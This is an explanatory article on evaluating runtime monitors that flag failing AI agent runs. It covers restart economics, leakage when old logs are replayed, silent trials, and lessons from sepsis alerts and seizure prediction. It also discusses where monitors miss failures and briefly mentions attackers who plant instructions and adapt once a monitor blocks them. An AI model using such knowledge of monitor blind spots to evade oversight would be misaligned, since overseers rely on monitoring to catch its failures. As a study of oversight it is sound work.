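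A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of disruption, since an agent that succeeds 11% of the time solves only five or six of 50 tasks. Chance also affects both rates. If an agent solves each task half the time, an intervention that does nothing will seem to recover half of the failures and disrupt half of the successes. The net change will still be zero on average, but neither rate will measure the intervention's effect. Running the agent twice without intervention would show how large the two rates are by chance.

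Better prediction would have helped only a little. On HotpotQA, intervening only in the runs that would otherwise fail, which requires perfect prediction, raised success by 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but that takes twice the computation and a perfect judge.

### Whether a restart can succeed

A clean restart doesn't confuse the agent, but it helps only if the new attempt can succeed within the remaining budget. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, express this as

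change in success rate = (1 − q) × recall × s − q × false-alarm rate × (1 − s)

where *q* is the current run's chance of success if it continues and *s* is the chance that the restarted run succeeds. The first part counts failures that the restart rescues, and the second counts successes that it loses. In their example, half of all runs would succeed, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so the monitor's accuracy is always 90%. If a restart never succeeds, the monitor lowers the success rate by 5 points. If a restart succeeds 80% of the time, it raises it by 35 points.

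Whether the monitor in the 1,000-run example helps also depends on the budget. If each task has a hard limit of ten steps, a restart at step 6 leaves only four, which is too few to finish, so the monitor rescues nothing and loses 45 successes. If each restart gets another ten steps and succeeds 90% of the time, the monitor rescues 81 tasks and loses 4.5, a net gain of about 77. The monitor lost money in the break-even calculation because the operator would retry every failed task anyway, so it could only save time.

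Jain and Vedam also replayed coding runs on seven tasks with a budget of 30 model calls, restarting any run still unfinished after 16. The success rate rose by 2.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the gain came entirely from one run. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it fell from 69% to 26% because many of its solutions came after the sixteenth call. A test set with many failures can also contain very few that acting on an alarm would fix. On five harder tasks, Luna failed 24 of 25 runs, but none of its attempts succeeded within the 14 calls that a restart would leave, so even a perfect alarm at call 16 would have gained nothing in the replay.

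The researchers used fixed cutoffs and did not test a trained monitor. They had only five attempts per task and model. None of the 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting was conclusive under their strict statistical rule.

What a restart keeps from the old run can matter as much as the alarm. Wang and colleagues used the same alarms, set for a 25% false-alarm rate, to trigger two kinds of restart. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. Giving the new run the old run's code edits, which it could ignore, raised the success rate to 71.8%. With alarms set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the second kind raised success by 3 to 4 percentage points across three models and used 20% to 37% more tokens.

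Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, offer an explanation for the poor result of starting afresh. A run can fail because the task is hard, the model is weak, or the attempt happened to go wrong, and retrying mainly helps with the last of these. The predictors they tested mostly recognised hard tasks and weak models. But bad attempts are common. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between attempts by the same model at the same task, so a monitor that could detect bad attempts would find many failing runs where retrying could help.

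An extra attempt can also raise the success rate without any monitoring during the run. Shi and Assunção calculated that passing every failed task to a second model would raise the share of tasks solved by 6.9 percentage points, assuming that the operator could tell which runs had failed. Evaluators should therefore compare a monitor that triggers restarts with a policy that gets the same number of attempts.

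### Predicting the benefit of intervening

A monitor can also learn to predict what a response would achieve. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and then separately tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Handing over was best at 46% of the points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, and quitting was best at 48%. These two groups were mixed throughout the upper range of the failure score, so no threshold on it could separate them, even after recalibration.

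They then kept the monitor's inputs and design the same but trained it on how well the handover turned out instead of whether the run failed. Regret, the value lost by not making the best choice at each point, fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

A live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 as the expert. The system that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% succeeded. A system trained on the results of the different responses handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

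The benefit depends on how much the expert can do. On two reasoning benchmarks, where the same model checked its own answer after an alarm, regret fell by 0.03 or less. The live result is also modest by the researchers' own measure, which subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success. Quitting every task at the start would have scored only 0.03 lower than their best system.

### When a failure does serious harm

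Most of these studies count time, tokens and lost successes, so the worst that a failing run can do is waste an attempt. The verdict can change if it can also do damage. Gao gives a general objective for such cases, though without measuring the costs:

value = benefit × detection rate − cost × false-alarm rate − monitoring cost

In the 1,000-run example, suppose that each failing run does harm worth *H* restarts unless an alarm comes in time, and that only 30 of the 90 correct alarms do. The monitor then prevents harm worth 30*H* and saves 36 in steps as before. The 45 false alarms still cost 82, plus 5*H* because the replacement runs can do harm too. The monitor breaks even when

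30H + 36 = 82 + 5H

which gives *H* = 1.84. If the harm is worth more than about two restarts, the monitor that lost money is now worth using. With harm worth 100 restarts, the break-even false-alarm rate rises from 2.2% to 26%.

In this example, the break-even rate stays below 30% however large the harm, because the monitor stops only 30% of failing runs in time. Above 30%, the monitor would replace good runs at a higher rate than it prevented harm in bad ones, leaving the operator with more harm per completed task.

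Serious harm also has to be common enough to justify the interruptions. If one run in 10,000 does as much harm as 1,000 restarts and the monitor stops 30% of such runs in time, it prevents harm equal to 300 restarts per 10,000 runs on average. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also restart about 500 good runs, a loss equal to more than 800 restarts. The result could reverse if the operator instead paused each flagged run for a review that caused a tenth of the loss of a restart. The 500 false alarms would then cause a loss equal to only 50 restarts, and the review would still prevent the harm if the reviewer recognised the harmful run.

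When the harm is large enough, a monitor can also be worse than intervening every time. Medical researchers check for this by comparing a prediction model with treating every patient and with treating none, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes. Suppose that the response is a review, that all 90 correct alarms now come in time, and that reviewing every run would catch all 100 failures. Let preventing one failure be worth *V* needless reviews. Using the monitor is better than reviewing nothing if 90*V* is more than 45, so *V* must be above 0.5. It is better than reviewing everything if

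90V − 45 > 100V − 900

so *V* must be below 85.5. If a failure is worse than that, catching the ten that the monitor misses justifies 855 more needless reviews, and the operator should review every run.

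## Replaying logs and testing the monitor on live runs

An operator's calculation that a monitor is worth using may be wrong, because it depends on rates measured on old runs. A cautious operator checks those rates in stages, first by replaying old logs, then by running the monitor silently on live work, and finally by letting it act on a random share of runs. Hospitals have published the most results from such tests, because they have used sepsis alarms for years, and researchers have worked on predicting epileptic seizures for even longer.

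### Freezing everything the monitor reads

A log replayed one step at a time preserves what the agent saw, but many monitors also consult company records, documents or a memory of earlier incidents, all of which can change after the run ends.

In the sales run, the agent delivered a wrong total because one region reported in euros. Suppose someone later added "EUR" to that region's column heading to prevent a repeat. A monitor that opens the spreadsheet during a replay can now see the new heading at step 3, six steps before the note that first revealed the problem. It gets the answer even though the evaluator has hidden every later step of the run.

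The evaluator has to restore each record, document and memory entry as it stood at the step being replayed. The monitor can be newer than the runs, as long as nobody used those runs to train it or set its threshold.

*A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out this rule for search systems that remember earlier queries. Each entry in the memory must be dated by when the system observed the event, regardless of when someone built the memory. An evaluator can therefore build a memory in December to replay a day in March, as long as the replay uses only entries dated before the moment being tested. A summary of several events takes the date of the latest one.

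### Hindsight gain

Zhou and colleagues also measure how much a careless replay inflates the score:

hindsight gain = score with memory from the whole log − score with memory from before the query

Their systems had to find the tables and text passages needed to answer a question, and the score was the share of relevant items among the first 100 results. For each query, both versions searched the same documents with the same method and could consult up to 32 remembered queries, but not the stored record of the query being tested.

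The hindsight gain was between 2.62 and 5.24 percentage points in all 12 combinations of document collection, query order and search method. On another collection, where the queries had real timestamps, it was 2.72 points (95% interval 1.75 to 3.71).

The leak also made the memory look better than it was. With past queries only, the memory made results 6.57 to 14.37 points worse than having no memory. Adding later queries made that loss look between a third and a half smaller. In a simulation where memory did help, later information inflated the benefit by 4.11 to 9.58 points. A developer relying on the replay with the leak could keep a harmful component or overrate a useful one.

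The leak was larger for queries earlier in the log, where more future information was available. The gain averaged 7.26 points for queries a fifth of the way through and 1.43 points for queries four fifths of the way through.

A gain of zero doesn't prove that a replay is free of later information, because that information may happen to leave the score unchanged. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measure what share of the memory entries used date from after the test moment, and reject the replay unless that share is zero. The remedy is to rebuild the memory from the original log and rerun the test, since deleting the affected results instead would change which queries the test covers.

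These figures come from document search, so they don't indicate how large the leak would be for a monitor, but the method applies directly to monitors. An evaluator can replay each run twice at the same threshold, once with the monitor's memory from the time of the run and once with today's. If recall is 70% with the old memory and 90% with today's, the hindsight gain is 20 points and the figure to report is 70%. The evaluator should also compare false-alarm rates, since the extra memory may change those as well as recall.

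### How doctors' orders gave away the answer

Some leaks remain even when a replay is correctly dated. Information may have been available at the time only because a person had already noticed the problem.

The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital alarm whose AUROC fell sharply when evaluators excluded late predictions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital's alert threshold was 6.

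| Predictions counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The alert would then give the doctor no new information. The AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before the blood culture order and 0.61 for those made before the fluids order. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis.

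Leaked suspicion does not explain the whole drop. The model also had less data early on, with a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller decline than the Epic model's drop from 0.62 to 0.47.

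Differences in record length may have lowered the figures further, because each patient's score was the highest in the period counted. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay for other patients was 86 hours, so the model had many more chances to give them a high score.

Agent logs can contain the same kind of leak. A user may type "stop, that's the wrong account", or another safeguard may block a tool call. A live monitor is allowed to read either signal, but an alarm raised afterward is of little use. Evaluators should report separately how many failures the monitor flagged before any person or other safeguard reacted.

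### Running silently on live work

In a silent trial, the monitor scores live work using a threshold fixed beforehand, but nobody sees its alarms. Each run therefore ends as it would have without the monitor, and the evaluator can count the false alarms. The monitor also has to handle late or missing data and current tasks, which a replay may not reproduce. De Negri and colleagues have published their probes with thresholds for three false-alarm budgets, so another group could test them in a silent trial without choosing its own threshold.

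*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 stays in 2024 at three Massachusetts hospitals, where the second version of the Epic model ran silently. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. One analysis used a single score per patient, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. Nobody can identify those eight hours until onset, and using only them discards any earlier false alarms in the septic patients.

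They then checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals let staff mute alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts caused later correct ones to be muted. A silent trial should therefore include the rule the operator will use for repeated alerts.

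The alerts that did come before sepsis had a median lead of two hours, which may still be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. An alert with a two-hour lead would come five hours after that. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports an even shorter median lead, zero minutes, for the first version of the model in two emergency departments in 2023.

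Other tests of the second version have gone better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version issued alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. Across sites, the new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's was 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before the first sign of clinicians' suspicion. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, which the hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study had not done. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also reports little or no drop in AUROC for predictions made before orders for cultures and antibiotics, though under one definition the AUROC fell to 0.75 before the first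 lactate order.

So the collapse that Kamran and colleagues found is not inevitable. But even the better results don't provide a threshold that works at every site. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, and Wong and colleagues found those scores after they knew the outcomes.

Live alerts can also affect the labels. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, those orders can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. The silent version could not affect the labels this way, which may have favoured the new version in the comparison.

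For agents, the hardest part of a silent trial is often finding the failures the monitor missed. In the 1,000-run example, reviewing the 135 flagged runs would give the precision but not the recall, because ten failures are among the 865 unflagged runs. A reviewer who checks 100 unflagged runs at random has a 29% chance of finding none of the ten, and might conclude that the monitor misses nothing.

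### Seizure prediction and the need for a stated window

In the decade before 2003, researchers reported that they could predict epileptic seizures at least 20 minutes ahead from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Most had tested their methods on a few short recordings made just before seizures, with too little data from other times to measure false alarms. Later studies with stricter methods could not confirm the early results.

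Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003), in *The seizure prediction characteristic*, proposed that evaluators judge every method against three stated limits:

- The prediction horizon is the minimum time between the alarm and the seizure, which the patient or a device needs in order to respond.
- The occurrence period is the window after the horizon in which the seizure must begin.
- The maximum false-prediction rate is the highest number of false alarms per hour that the patient can accept.

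A seizure that begins before the horizon has passed doesn't count as predicted, because the warning came too late to use. The window needs a limit because a long one makes success easy. If alarms come at random, the share of seizures they "predict" is

1 − e^(−false alarms per hour × length of the window in hours)

With one false alarm an hour and a 50-minute window, random alarms would predict 57% of seizures, and evenly spaced ones would predict 83%.

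Winterhalder and colleagues applied these limits to a published method, using 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients with 88 seizures. With a 30-minute window and between 1 and 3.6 false alarms a day, the method predicted 21% to 42% of seizures. Random alarms at the higher rate would have predicted about 7%, so the method did better than chance. But patients with this kind of epilepsy normally have about three seizures a month. At 3.6 false alarms a day, 97% of alarms would be false even if the method predicted every seizure.

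Evaluators should also split an agent's logs by date if the monitor will have to work on future runs. *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast* (Carmo, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes studies that split recordings at random from those that train only on past recordings and test on later ones. One method in the review had an AUROC of 0.91 with a random split and 0.75 with a split by time, although the two results came from different groups of 15 and 12 patients.

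*Seizure forecasting* (Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues, 2023) reports that forecasting seizures eventually proved feasible in a trial in people. In that trial, patients' own records of their seizures did not correlate significantly with the seizures that the recordings picked up. User complaints could be an equally poor record of an agent's failures.

Researchers still don't routinely state the limits. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows* (Alasade, Gehani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies from 2016 to 2025 and found that they reported false alarms inconsistently and included few tests on outside data.

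### Letting the monitor act on a random share of runs

Good results in a silent trial don't show that acting on the alarms will help. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the Epic model. To measure the benefit, the operator has to let the monitor act. But if the operator stops every flagged run, nobody will know how many would have succeeded.

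One solution is for the system to act on a random half of the flagged runs and let the rest continue. In the 1,000-run example, about 68 of the 135 flagged runs would continue and about 45 of those would fail, so the operator could still estimate the monitor's precision. Comparing the two halves would show the effect of the response.

Suppose that a third of flagged runs succeed if left alone and 60% succeed if the system restarts them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 51 flagged runs in each half, or about 760 runs in total. If the operator instead switched the monitor on for a random half of all runs, overall success would rise only from 90% to 93.6%, and detecting that would take about 1,800 runs.

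The larger trial captures effects that the smaller one misses, such as delays in runs that never trigger an alarm. In either trial, runs that affect one another should get the same treatment, so the operator should randomise whole tasks if an agent retries failed tasks, and whole teams if several agents share a memory.

Letting a flagged bank transfer go through for the sake of a trial would be reckless. For actions like that, the operator can either compare two safe responses, such as blocking the transfer and holding it for review, or run the trial in a sandbox.

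### What carries over to AI agents

Agents are easier to test than patients because an evaluator can give an agent the same task many times, whereas each patient's illness happens only once. In a simulation, the evaluator can also return to the moment of the alarm and try each possible response. The monitor still needs testing on live runs, because a simulation may leave out the changing data, impatient users and unusual requests that cause false alarms.

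Agents are harder to test than clinical models because they change faster. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first in August 2025. A company may replace an agent's model several times in a year, and Dubey's monitor became unreliable after one such change. A long trial could be out of date before it ended. Operators can repeat a short silent trial before each change of model, and keep withholding the response from a small random share of low-risk alarms. Attackers also make agents harder to test, because someone who plants instructions for an agent may change tactics once a monitor starts blocking them, and a silent trial can't reveal that.

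Rare harm is difficult to study in any live trial. If one run in 10,000 does serious damage, 100,000 silent runs will contain about ten such cases. If the monitor caught nine of them, that would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. The same trial would give a very precise false-alarm rate, so an operator could measure false alarms on live work and recall on planted attacks.

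There is little published evidence on agent monitors from live work. Anthropic's miss rate for the Claude Code checker comes from a few dozen real cases, OpenAI's monitor reviews transcripts after the fact, and the live test in *Calibration Is Not Control* used a text game. None of this evidence compares real work where a monitor could intervene with similar work where it could not.
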